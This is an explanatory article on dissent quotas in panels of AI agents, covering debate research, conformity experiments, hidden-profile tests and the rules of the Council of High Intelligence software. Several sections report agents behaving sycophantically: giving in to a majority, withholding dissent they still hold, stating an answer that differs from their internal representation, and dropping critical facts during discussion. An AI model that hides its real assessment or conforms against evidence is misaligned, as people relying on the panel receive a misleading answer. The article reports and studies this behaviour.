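# Dissent quotas in panels of AI agents, and whether early agreement is a sign of failure

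## Panels of AI agents and the rule that orders them to disagree

A panel of AI agents is a group of agents that answer the same question, see one another's answers and return a joint one. Each agent is a running copy of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, with its own instructions and, often, tools such as web search. The agents on a panel may use the same model or models from competing companies. Some designers give their panels a dissent quota, a rule that requires a minimum amount of objection or orders some agents to object when too many agree too soon.

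### Why people build panels

A reader can't tell from a single answer what it left out. In *Multi-Agent Deliberation* (2026), the developer Blake Crosley describes asking one agent to check part of a web service for security problems. The agent looked at the login, input handling and access rules and found nothing wrong. A second agent, told to act as a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems), noticed that the service did not limit the queries it accepted, so an attacker could overload the database. Crosley concludes that one perspective cannot challenge its own assumptions and that no amount of work on the prompt would fix this. It is understandable that he wanted a second look, but his conclusion goes too far, since the second agent found the problem after being given a different prompt.

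"Penetration tester" is a persona here, a role that a prompt gives to an agent. Personas are an easy way to make copies of one model behave differently. Some name a profession and others a famous thinker. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of panels in legal reasoning, reports gains of up to 8% over strong single agents in some settings, though the best way to run the debate depended heavily on how capable the underlying model was. A persona changes what an agent looks for but not what the model learned in training. Bryce Engelland warns in *Why consensus is not verification*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, that personas built on one model keep the same blind spots.

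The other argument for panels is mathematical and dates to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Under a majority vote, the answer that more than half of the agents give becomes the panel's answer. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if the voters judge independently and each is right more often than wrong, adding voters makes the majority more reliable. For example, if agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time in a panel of five and about 87% in a panel of seven.

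Fujie (2026) points out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that adding advisers also makes a split more likely. Five agents like those in the example all agree only about 17% of the time, and seven only about 8%. Fujie shows that when each adviser's accuracy is below 80%, a visible split becomes more likely than a correct majority once there are enough advisers. So such a panel can be working well and still look divided most of the time.

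All of this depends on independence, and a panel deliberately gives some of it up. A simple vote can be taken by drawing many answers from one model, keeping them separate and counting them. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) explains that each round of a debate instead builds on the outputs of the previous round, which gives agents a chance to catch each other's mistakes.

### One run, from first answers to verdict

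*Agreement is a Bug*, by the developer nyk, writing as nyk_builderz (2026), describes a procedure with three rounds. In each round, every agent on the panel answers or replies once. One of nyk's example questions is whether a software team should keep all its code in one repository or spread it over several.

In the first round, each agent writes its own analysis, of at most 400 words, without seeing the others. One agent might favour a single repository because a change that touches several programs then stays in one place. Another might favour several because each team can then work to its own schedule. Designers separate the agents so that the first answer doesn't influence the rest. Crosley once tested for this influence by having two agents rate the risk of the same plan for releasing software. The first agent gave it 0.45. When the second agent could see that score, it gave 0.48; when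 it could not, it gave 0.72 and raised a risk that was absent from the other run. One pair of runs is very little evidence, especially since a model's scores can vary from run to run.

In the second round, each agent reads everything from the first and replies. Under nyk's rules, it must name the position it most disagrees with and explain why, identify the point that most strengthens its own case, and report what changed its view. It must also respond to at least two other agents by name.

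Panels are also vulnerable to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the views of whoever it is dealing with, even when it had a better answer of its own. Most users encounter it as flattery, but on a panel the pressure comes from the other agents. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* lists the risk that agents will settle on a wrong answer together as one drawback of debate. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) cites 2025 work by Cui and colleagues on "silent agreement", in which agents give in to the majority's answer.

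In the third round, each agent states its final position in 100 words or fewer and may not add new arguments. Suppose five agents began three to two in favour of a single repository and finished five to nil. The final tally doesn't show whether the two in the minority recognised a better argument or gave way because they were outnumbered.

The panel then votes on a single answer, or a moderator combines the positions into one. A moderator is an agent, or sometimes an ordinary program, that runs the discussion. It passes the answers between the agents, decides when to stop and often writes up the result. Designers also call it a judge, a leader or a chairman. In LLM Council, a web application by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, several companies' models answer separately and then rank one another's answers without knowing which model wrote which. A "chairman" model then writes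 the final text, as Tom's Guide's *Cet outil bluffant compile ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude et Grok* explains.

How a panel reaches its final answer affects its accuracy. Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), whose figures Crosley cites, found that voting improved results on reasoning tasks by 13.2%, while procedures that require consensus improved results on knowledge tasks by 2.8%. The method also affects whether readers learn of a minority view, because a published vote count shows any disagreement, while a synthesis shows it only if the moderator includes it.

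### Panels in research and in products

Du and colleagues described the method in 2023 and called it multi-agent debate. Several copies of a model proposed answers and argued over them for several rounds until they reached a common one. That same year, Liang and colleagues had agents argue tit for tat while a judge managed the debate and gave the final solution.

The literature grew quickly after that. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies: 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although their search ended in July of that year. In most of the designs, every agent reads everything the other agents write, and a vote decides the answer. Motger and colleagues conclude that researchers adopted this pattern by convention and did not systematically compare it with the alternatives, so a finding that "debate" works or fails may apply only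 to this design. The word covers about a dozen design decisions, and many papers leave some of them unstated.

Companies now sell panels too, and at least one sells a panel as a single model. Customers of xAI's Grok 4.20 multi-agent model, which is still in beta, can have either 4 or 16 agents discuss a query, and a leader agent writes the answer, according to the company's documentation, *Multi Agent*. By default, customers receive only the leader's answer and a record of the tools used, so they can't see whether the other agents agreed or how quickly.

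Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has an experimental feature, off by default, in which several copies of Claude exchange messages and challenge one another's findings. In the first sample prompt in its documentation, Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, one of three agents is told to play devil's advocate, so ordered dissent (objections an agent raises because it was told to) is already part of the standard advice.

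Some products with "council" in the name are closer to comparisons. Microsoft's Model Council gives one question to a GPT model and a Claude model, keeps both reports whole and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. Neither model replies to the other, so the process can't make them converge.

Panels are expensive compared with a single answer because every agent writes and also reads what the others write. Crosley estimated that one deliberation, at February 2026 prices, cost roughly 70 to 90 cents with three agents and $2.25 to $3 with ten. He runs one for only about a tenth of his decisions, those where his system's confidence is low.

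### Where the term "dissent quota" comes from

People were suspicious of agreement among agents before anyone set a quota for dissent. Crosley's post of 13 February 2026, subtitled "When Agreement Is the Bug", describes what happened when he asked an agent to look into improving one part of his software. The agent started other agents, which started more, and after seven minutes 23 of them were running, at a cost of $4.80. All of them agreed that the part needed improvement, and none asked whether the investigation had the right scope. Crosley concluded that their agreement had been the dangerous failure. But the agents may have agreed simply because he had asked them for improvements, and his immediate fix was to cap the number of agents.

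The post by nyk followed in March. After trying more than 40 decisions about software architecture and strategy with Claude Code, nyk reported that the biggest failures were blind spots from having a single perspective. The remedy was a panel of 11 personas, most of them historical figures, arranged in pairs of opposites. For example, Aristotle, who sorts everything into categories, is paired with Lao Tzu, who sees the categories as the problem. The publicly available software is called Council of High Intelligence and has since grown to 18 personas.

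The term "dissent quota" comes from the software's README, the page that introduces the program to new users. Gitpedia's *Council of high intelligence* (2026) reproduces the README, which lists the quota as one of several checks against groupthink. If more than 70% of the members agree too early, two of them must steelman the opposing view. To steelman a view is to make the strongest case for it, one that its supporters would accept as their own.

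Christopher Allen, who keeps a public collection of notes on AI personas, wrote about the software soon afterwards. His longer analysis, *nyk_builderz (2026) Council of High Intelligence Structured Disagreement*, observes that the step containing the quota appears in the software but not in the original post's procedure. In a shorter note, he claims that the quota treats convergence, the movement of the agents' stated answers towards one answer, as a signal of failure, where one might have expected it to count as success. He also claims that a forced steelman is harder than mere disagreement and produces output of a different quality.

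Allen tests neither claim. His analysis lists the lack of any empirical evaluation among the software's limitations, noting that nobody had run a controlled comparison or measured whether the council reaches better decisions than something simpler. He still expects trouble without such a rule. *Structured Disagreement Through Persona Review* argues that reviewers who can see each other's feedback drift into consensus "through politeness and anchoring", and that the minority report is often the most valuable thing a review produces.

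Even so, the advice has spread well beyond programmers. *Using an AI “Council” to Improve Reasoning, Verification, and Decision-Making* (Stephen Toback, 2026), a guide on a Duke University site, says that if all the roles agree immediately, the prompt is probably not adversarial enough. Toback explains that ChatGPT wrote the guide and that he edited it.

Other designers treat agreement as a good sign. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a Model Council that puts each query to three models, and Engelland reports that Perplexity treats their convergence as a sign of confidence and their divergence as a reason to slow down. Engelland expresses both views in the same article, warning that agreement between models often reflects shared blind spots, then telling executives a few paragraphs later that when their AI advisers agree, "that's your green light".

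Both readings can be right, for different panels. If the five agents in the earlier example judged independently, a unanimous answer would be correct about 99% of the time, and ordering two of them to argue against it would mostly waste money. If they had copied one another, or had all learned the same mistake, their unanimity might be little stronger evidence than one agent's answer. Evaluating dissent quotas therefore means asking whether ordering agents to dissent improves a panel's answers, and what agreement between models shows.

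## Premature consensus and how a panel reaches it

Premature consensus is agreement that a panel reaches before it has used the information or objections that could have changed its answer. Suppose five agents review a software release, and one finds a fault but leaves it out of its reply because the other four approve. Their agreement is premature even if the release goes well. The final vote alone can't reveal premature consensus because it doesn't show what the panel left unused.

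One way to look for premature consensus is to follow the discussion round by round. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, hold that agreement is desirable only when it comes from sustained, reasoned exchange. They score each agent's position from −2 to 2, measure the spread in every round, and divide the largest drop in a single round by the total drop. If the spread falls from 1.5 to 0.4 in one round and then to 0.3 over the next two, the ratio is 0.92. If it falls steadily from 1.5 to 0.3 over three rounds, the ratio is 0.33. Pitre and colleagues treat a high ratio as premature collapse, but the ratio measures speed, and a panel can agree quickly for good reasons.

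### Agreement that looks premature

The most common good reason for early agreement is an easy question. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. On almost four in five questions, all the copies gave the same answer before any of them had seen another's. A panel may also split at first and agree one round later because an agent pointed out an arithmetic mistake, which is what the panel is for.

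Agents can also start with the same wrong answer, for instance because they learned it from similar training data. No agent then gives way to the others or withholds an objection, and the first-round answers look the same as they would on an easy question.

Chance is harder to rule out, because a language model picks its words partly at random and an agent may change its answer between rounds for no reason that involves the other agents. Hao and colleagues measured this on the questions where the five copies disagreed. Each copy answered again under three conditions: with no information about the others, with the others' answers, and with their answers and reasoning. With no information about the others, 37% of the answers changed. Anyone who only compared the answers before and after a discussion would have attributed many of these changes to the other agents.

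Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to another agent's answer when it saw one. By that standard, 29% of the agents that kept their answers alone conformed. On a set of graduate-level science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when neutrally asked to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider. So the second round of nyk's procedure, which asks every agent to report what changed its view, may itself cause some of those changes.

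Even conformity in this strict sense can improve an answer. Of the 960 cases, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another.

### What discussion does on average

If agents move in both directions, discussion may neither help nor harm on average. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that this is true under certain conditions. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight and picks answers in proportion to the weights. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

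An agent with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one has a 60% chance of being right. Suppose it reads five answers, each of which also has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three will be right and two wrong, which brings its weights to 9 and 6 and leaves its chance of being right at 60%. In a particular run, it might read five right answers and rise to 73%, or five wrong ones and fall to 40%. Panels therefore drift towards agreement, some on the right answer and some on a wrong one, while the average chance of being right across many panels stays the same. This process is a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the present one, as with a gambler's money in a fair game.

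The agents in this theoretical model count answers and ignore the reasons for them, which is a strong assumption about debate. The experiments still came out much as the theory predicts. Choi and colleagues ran panels of five agents on seven tests, using two small models, and the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round. A majority vote on the first answers, with no discussion, averaged 76.9% with one model and 72.4% with the other, while the best form of debate averaged 73.8% and 69.9%. Discussion can make the vote less accurate without making individual agents less accurate, because agents that have copied one another no longer make independent mistakes.

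Hao and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-4o. The majority was right on 77.35% of questions both after the agents had read one another's reasoning and after each had reconsidered alone. Discussion corrected the majority on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, and it used 57% more text.

Choi and colleagues also tried nearly the opposite of a dissent quota, requiring any agent whose answer matched the previous round's majority to keep it. In two-round debates this raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote's accuracy. The rule helped because the majority was usually right, which is an obstacle for any quota that unsettles majorities.

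The theorem assumes that an agent's chance of being right equals the average among the agents it reads, and that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) compare it with a 2025 result by Hu and colleagues, who assume that each response is evidence about the underlying idea and that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative. Under those assumptions, discussion raises expected accuracy and can beat the first vote. The two results are compatible, because whether discussion helps depends on whether right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, and that varies.

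Discussion can make a panel less accurate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) mixed stronger and weaker models in panels of three. With one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents, the accuracy of the majority answer on a general-knowledge test fell from 40% to 28% after discussion. On school mathematics, the same panel improved from 61% to 65%. These are small, old models, and the size of the drop may not carry over to current ones.

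### When a correct minority can win

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model why some panels recover from a wrong majority and others don't. Each agent has a private answer and makes a public statement, either of which can be right or wrong. In each round, an agent reads the statements of several others. If most of them match its private answer, it states that answer.

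If the majority's answer differs from the agent's private answer, the agent states the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate, and otherwise states its own. After stating the majority's answer, the agent changes its private answer to match with probability a, the internalization rate.

An agent that states its own answer may still reconsider it, with probability ρ times the share of visible statements that disagree with it. After reconsidering, it ends on the right answer with probability r. So if every visible statement disagrees with it, a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability ρr, and a right agent switches to the wrong one with probability ρ(1 − r). The net correction rate is the difference, γ = ρ(2r − 1), which is positive only if reconsidering leads to the right answer more than half the time.

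This example uses a very large panel in which nearly everyone is wrong and 100 agents are right, with a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, so γ = 0.6. If c is 0.4, 40 of the 100 withhold their answer, and half of those privately abandon it. The other 60 speak up. Everyone they can see disagrees, so they all reconsider, and 48 stay right. Their statements also make some of the wrong agents reconsider, and 48 of these switch to the right answer. The table compares this with a panel that withholds more.

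| Agents with the right answer after one round, starting from 100 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld it but kept it in private | 20 | 35 |
| Stated it and kept it | 48 | 24 |
| Newly persuaded by those who stated it | 48 | 24 |
| Total | 116 | 83 |

The correct minority grows by 16% a round at the lower withholding rate and shrinks by 17% at the higher one. In general, each round multiplies a small correct minority by 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ, where c is the withholding rate. The term ca is the loss from agents that withhold and then adopt the majority's answer, and (1 − c)γ is the gain from agents that speak up. The loss and gain balance at the critical withholding rate, c* = γ/(γ + a), which is about 0.55 in this example. The correct minority grows below this rate and dies out above it.

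A higher internalization rate, a, lowers c*, the withholding rate above which a panel loses its correct minority. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, c* falls to 0.4. A panel with a withholding rate of 0.45 would then lose its correct minority, which would have grown when a was 0.5.

The threshold applies only to recovery from a wrong majority. When nearly everyone is already right and γ is positive, the panel stays right no matter how much its agents withhold. When the first answers are more evenly divided and c is above the threshold, the starting share of right answers determines where the panel ends up. The formula also assumes that each agent sees at least three others and that there are only two answers. With more options, the wrong agents may split among different wrong answers, which makes recovery easier.

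### Tests on hidden-profile tasks

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model with hidden-profile tasks, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised for human groups in 1985. Each member holds some clues that the others lack. The clues that everyone has favour the wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by pooling what they know.

In the main version, five agents choose between two job candidates, and the better one has more positive findings. All five read a briefing that contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical agent also has private notes with one more finding for the weaker candidate and two more for the stronger. It therefore counts four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, and picks the wrong person. An informed agent has enough extra findings to get the answer right alone. Mansuri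 and colleagues varied the number of informed agents from none to three. If all five agents shared their notes, the stronger candidate would always have more positive findings.

The discussion ran for three rounds. In each one, an agent made a public recommendation and could disclose one of its findings. It also gave a separate answer that no other agent would see. Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models, each under three conditions: an instruction to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, no special instruction, and an instruction to value cohesion and defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong.

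Agents withheld more as the pressure to conform increased. The panel's gain in accuracy from the start of discussion to the end shrank as the withholding rate rose above the panel's own threshold. The same pattern appeared on two of three other sets of tasks. On the third, which required agents to combine facts from several documents, net correction was negative throughout and the relationship was unclear.

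Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, withheld less than the others. They still stayed above the threshold under all three instructions, because they more often adopted the majority's answer in private as well. Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in several models, or reduced it as far as possible. Withholding didn't change consistently, but net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six models they compared. Reasoning models also tended to disclose findings that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, disclosed more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion.

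Those comparisons can't show that withholding causes the smaller gain, so Mansuri and colleagues also set c directly in four models. When the software replaced every public statement with the majority's answer (c = 1), the gain almost disappeared. When it used the agent's private answer instead (c = 0), only GPT-4o-mini gained more. The other three models' public and private answers already matched.

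That last result complicates the paper's title. Mansuri and colleagues count an agent as withholding if it states the majority's answer after giving a different private answer in the previous round. This includes agents whose private answer has changed by the time they speak, perhaps because they read new evidence. In most of the rounds counted for the reasoning models, the private answer had moved to the majority along with the public one, so the agent had no dissent left to withhold. The evidence that agents hide disagreement they still hold comes mainly from GPT-4o-mini and from the panels told to value cohesion.

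An order to speak up therefore has a limited effect. It lowers c, and in the formula a correct minority can grow if c is low enough and γ is positive. When c is zero, the value of a has no effect. But the order can only bring out an answer that an agent still has. If agents privately adopt the majority's answer as soon as they see it, they will repeat that answer even when told to be candid. The order also doesn't raise a low γ, which means that agents who hear the dissent seldom come to the right answer because of it.

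An agent that alone has the right answer can have little influence on its peers. Hao and colleagues built sets of four peer answers, varying how many were right, and showed them to GPT-4o. With no right answers in the set, GPT-4o was correct 5.6% of the time. One right answer raised that to 14%, two to 61% and three to 89%.

The model tracks only whether answers are right and leaves out evidence, and it underestimates how often real panels recovered from a wrong start. Those recoveries happened when agents disclosed private clues. Requiring agents to disclose what they know might therefore help more than requiring them to disagree, at least on tasks like these.

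### What remains after an agent gives in

Even an agent's private answer may differ from what the model computes internally. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside the models. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer "Madrid", a model has to get from the building to Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. After an agent had answered correctly alone, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome".

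The share of agents that gave in ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemma-4-E4B at 25% and Qwen3.6-27B at 39%. Just before each agent answered, Ni and Zou translated its internal state into a ranking of the words it was most disposed to produce. They measured how often the middle step, Spain in this example, was in the top 100, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated country. Zero would mean the model represented Spain no more than an unrelated country.

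Among agents that had given in, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 for Gemma. Llama scored only 0.03, but this rose to 0.25 when Ni and Zou hid the agent's earlier answer from it. So these agents could state the majority's answer while still representing the first step towards their own.

Ni and Zou caution that an agent can represent a premise without believing the answer it leads to, so the agents may not have privately disagreed. A model may work out that the Sagrada Familia is in Spain just because the question mentions the building. Ni and Zou tried to show that the premise still mattered by artificially strengthening it inside the model, with mixed results. The original answer came back in up to 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 19% for the larger one, but the change had almost no effect in Gemma or Llama. When they let agents debate freely, a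 vote based on the agents' internal states was no more accurate than the stated answers, except in some later rounds with one model.

When Ni and Zou hid an agent's earlier answer from it, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions, up from 8%. Gemma and the larger Qwen model also gave in more often, while Llama gave in less. A designer who wants agents to resist giving in should probably start by checking whether they can see their earlier answers.

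### Facts that drop out of the discussion

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the definition of premature consensus directly, because they track information as well as answers. They split 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements, and GPT-5 marked the facts whose omission could change the judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, and the panel talked for three rounds.

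Before the discussion, the agents' statements contained nearly all the critical facts. By the end, between 22% and 72% of those facts no longer appeared in any agent's statement, depending on the model, the subject and whose statements each agent could read. Meanwhile, the agents' positions moved closer together.

Agents inevitably lose some facts when they rewrite their statements, so the useful comparison is with agents that didn't interact. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19% of the critical facts over three rounds when they worked alone and 68% when they all read one another's replies, so discussion clearly made the loss worse. But an agent that left a fact out of its third-round statement may still have taken it into account in the first round.

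Wan and colleagues also tested whether panels reached worse judgements, using cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The panels got 19% of them wrong. That figure probably overstates the harm, because the single model would also get some of these cases wrong on another try.

Agents told to be stubborn kept their positions much further apart than ordinary agents, but they preserved few, if any, additional facts. This is the most relevant result for dissent quotas, because it shows that disagreement on a panel doesn't guarantee that its members are still using what they know. Mixing models from different companies helped more. On the news stories, these mixed panels kept 60% of the critical facts, compared with 36% for panels that combined three versions of GPT.

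### How a shared leaning becomes a consensus

In the panels that Wan and colleagues studied, the final majority usually gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question as the underlying model did when asked directly. The two matched in about 65% to 75% of cases in most settings, even though the agents had started with assigned positions and different facts.

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studies how discussion strengthens an initial leaning. In one experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano recommended investments. Individually, they leaned towards American companies. When Okawa set the sampling temperature low, making the models' word choices less random, the panel settled on a heavily American portfolio within one or two rounds. At higher temperatures, the initial leaning had much less influence on the outcome.

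Okawa explains this with equations that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours while heat disrupts the alignment. A panel locks in when λz/T exceeds roughly 1, where λ is how strongly an agent follows the others, z is the number of others it sees, and T is the temperature. Letting agents see twice as many others therefore has the same effect as halving the temperature. In a panel of ordinary size, the change around this threshold is gradual.

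To isolate the effect, Okawa used choices with no right answer, such as picking one of two symbols or deciding whether Jane or John should get a set of tasks. Panels of identical models turned weak preferences into strong ones. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 or −1 is unanimity, the average result for panels of three identical agents ranged from −0.7 to 0.5. Panels that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek ranged from −0.5 to 0.2. The theory doesn't fit every model equally well. Okawa's estimates of λ for the GPT models were negative on the task with names, which would mean that they resisted the others' answers. Yet GPT panels were among those that locked in.

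In this account, a slight shared preference and some tendency to follow one another are enough to bring the agents to premature consensus, even if none of them withholds an objection. The panel would already have settled by the time a dissent quota measured agreement, if the first measurement came after the second round.

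## How a dissent quota works: trigger, threshold, dissenters and follow-up

Anyone who designs a dissent quota has to decide what counts as agreement, how much of it is too much, which agents must object, what to tell them, and what the panel does with their objections. The Council of High Intelligence, the software that gave dissent quotas their name, first measures agreement after the second round, by which time every agent has read what all the others wrote.

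### Two rules under one name

The README describes the Council's quota in one sentence, but the program runs on a much longer instruction file that a coordinator agent follows step by step. The June 2026 copy in SkillsMP's *council* contains two separate rules.

One rule is a standing minimum, and it is the only rule the file calls a "dissent quota". After the second round, at least two members must have raised objections that don't overlap, however divided the panel already is. If fewer than two have, the coordinator writes to members that went along with the majority, telling them that the council requires dissent and asking for their strongest objection in 150 words.

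The other is an agreement check, triggered when more than 70% of the members share a core position. The coordinator then picks the two members most likely to dissent. These two must assume the consensus is wrong, describe the strongest alternative, and say what evidence would reverse the decision. This is the rule in the README, although the prompt doesn't use the word "steelman".

Both rules were in the first version of the software, which Tessl's *council* reproduces. The coordinator could not declare a consensus until two members had objected. Agreement above 70% led to one counterfactual prompt, but this version did not specify who should answer it. A later version, Open Skill Index's *Learn-skills.dev council*, specified the two members most likely to dissent and the wording of the request for objections. The June 2026 copy keeps all of this and adds two measures to reduce conformity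 earlier in the process. It hides the members' names in the second round and tells them to change position only if they can name the flaw in their earlier argument.

The two rules don't always apply together. Suppose a panel of eleven splits eight to three and each of the three raises a different objection. That satisfies the standing minimum, but the coordinator still sends out two counterfactual prompts because 73% of the panel agrees. If a panel of three splits two to one, agreement is only 67%, which is too low to trigger those prompts. But if only the dissenter has objected, the coordinator must get an objection from one of the other two to meet the standing minimum. Both rules apply to a unanimous panel with no objections, and the same two agents may receive both prompts.

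A similar package called deliberate borrows nyk's slogan, "Agreement is a bug". According to Socket's *@faviovazquez/deliberate*, at least 30% of its agents must disagree in the second round, and unanimity produces a warning about groupthink. If every agent either accepts or rejects the leading position, this limits agreement to 70%, the same threshold as the Council's. But the two packages require different amounts of dissent when a panel exceeds that threshold. On a unanimous panel of eleven, the Council requires at least two objectors and deliberate requires at least four.

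The simplest standing rule gives a sceptic a permanent seat, as on the five-member board in ClaudSkills' *Dissent Board*. Nobody has to measure agreement, so there is no trigger to fail. But the panel has to produce an objection on every question, including the easy ones. A rule triggered by agreement will also often require objections on easy questions, because they produce the most agreement.

Both packages also have a quick mode without the quota. In deliberate, quick mode skips the second round, where the 30% minimum applies. The Council's quick mode skips cross-examination and the checks that follow it. The omission is odd because the June 2026 instructions describe quick mode as more prone to conformity than the full procedure. They rely instead on hidden names and the advice against changing position too easily.

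### What counts as agreement

The Council's coordinator has to judge whether members agree on their "core position", but the instructions don't define that term. Suppose three of five agents want to keep all their company's code in a single repository, a fourth wants to keep everything there except the payments code, and a fifth wants several repositories. The coordinator will find 80% agreement and order dissent if it groups the fourth agent with the first three, but it will find 60% and do nothing if it treats the fourth agent's answer as a separate position.

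A count of positions also ignores how confident the agents are. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, measure disagreement between two agents from the probabilities that they give to each possible answer. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the disagreement is

D = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. D is 0 when the agents give identical probabilities and 1 when they have no possible answer in common.

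Suppose two agents are choosing between two diagnoses. If one gives the first diagnosis a probability of 51% and the other gives it 99%, they vote the same way, but D is 0.27. If they give it 55% and 45%, they vote differently, but D is below 0.01. A rule based on votes would require dissent only in the first case, where the agents already differ a good deal.

Chang and Chang's system, MACI, measures the overlap in the agents' evidence separately from their disagreement. It divides the number of passages that both agents cite by the number that either cites. If the agents cite eight passages between them and share two, the overlap is 0.25. Chang and Chang treat falling disagreement together with rising overlap as a sign of genuine convergence, because the agents are then drawing on the same evidence.

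Crosley finds agreement more encouraging when the agents have different reasons for it. In the smallest version of his procedure, one agent argues for a plan and another against it, and he goes ahead if they agree for different reasons. This test makes more sense before a discussion, when different reasons for the same answer suggest that the agents worked independently. After a discussion, Chang and Chang's test makes more sense, because shared evidence then suggests that the agents have taken in what the others found. A coordinator who sees only the final vote can't judge whether the agents worked independently or whether they took in each other's findings.

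Some designers look for similarity in the replies. Crosley's software raises a warning if agents word their concerns the same way, if their scores are within 0.3 points of one another on a ten-point scale, or if personas with conflicting priorities all approve. In one review of a login system, five agents scored the security risk between 7.1 and 7.4. After he cleared some stored context that the agents shared, the scores ranged from 5.8 to 8.9. He attributes the narrower range to the shared context, which is plausible, but he ran each version only once.

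Two agents can use almost the same sentences about cost and risk and then recommend opposite plans, or approve the same plan in quite different words. Researchers have also built triggers from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. These triggers can recognise a paraphrase, but they still measure how similar the texts are, not the decisions. Crosley found that his detector couldn't tell copied agreement from real agreement once the reasoning looked independent. He tried to train a classifier to distinguish them, but he had fewer than 50 sessions to train it on.

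### What 70% means on a small panel

Percentages are clumsy for a panel of three. The table shows how many agents must agree to exceed 70% and how the two kinds of minimum grow with panel size.

| Agents on the panel | Agents that must agree to exceed 70% | Two objectors as a share of the panel | Objectors needed for a 30% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 67% | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 40% | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 29% | 3 |
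| 11 | 8 | 18% | 4 |
| 14 | 10 | 14% | 5 |
| 18 | 13 | 11% | 6 |

On a panel of three, agreement can only be 33%, 67% or 100%. Triggers of "more than 70%" and "more than 95%" are therefore the same rule, since both fire only when the panel is unanimous. On a panel of five, any cut-off from 60% to just under 80% requires four agents to agree. The exact figure matters only on larger panels.

Three is also the Council's usual size. Unless the user chooses otherwise, the coordinator picks the group of three personas that best suits the question. If all three agree, the coordinator must get objections from two of them, which is a majority of the panel. On the full panel of 18, two objections still satisfy the rule, even if the other 16 members have none.

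However, the minimum applies to objections, and an agent can object to a plan and still vote for it, so a panel of three can satisfy the quota and return a unanimous verdict. This may be what nyk intended, since the aim is to get objections considered, but it makes the quota much weaker than a rule requiring two members to vote against the plan.

The trigger also doesn't always match the Council's threshold for consensus, which Open Skill Index gives as a two-thirds majority. On a panel of three, two votes are enough for a consensus, but the agreement check fires only if all three members agree. On a panel of 18, a consensus takes twelve votes and the check takes thirteen. On panels of five or eleven, every majority large enough for a consensus also triggers the check.

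The persona whose speciality best matches the question gets a vote weighted at 1.5, while the others' votes count as 1. On a panel of three, the expert and one ally have 2.5 of the 3.5 votes, or 71%. The two non-experts have 57%, which falls short of a consensus. The instructions don't extend this weighting to the agreement check, but if a coordinator applied it there, a panel split two to one could exceed 70% whenever the expert was in the majority.

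### Where the threshold comes from

The instructions give no reason for choosing 70%. Crosley also uses 0.70 as his default, but as the minimum score a proposal must reach before work can continue. He requires higher scores for more important decisions, with 0.85 for security and 0.80 for software architecture, but 0.50 for documentation. So a result that the Council would treat as suspicious might be too low to pass one of Crosley's checks.

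Crosley's "consensus score" is closer to an approval rating than a measure of agreement. Agents rate each proposal for its impact, quality, feasibility, reusability and risk, and the software combines the ratings. If all five agents gave a plan 0.6 and the software averaged their ratings, the plan would fail even though the agents agreed perfectly.

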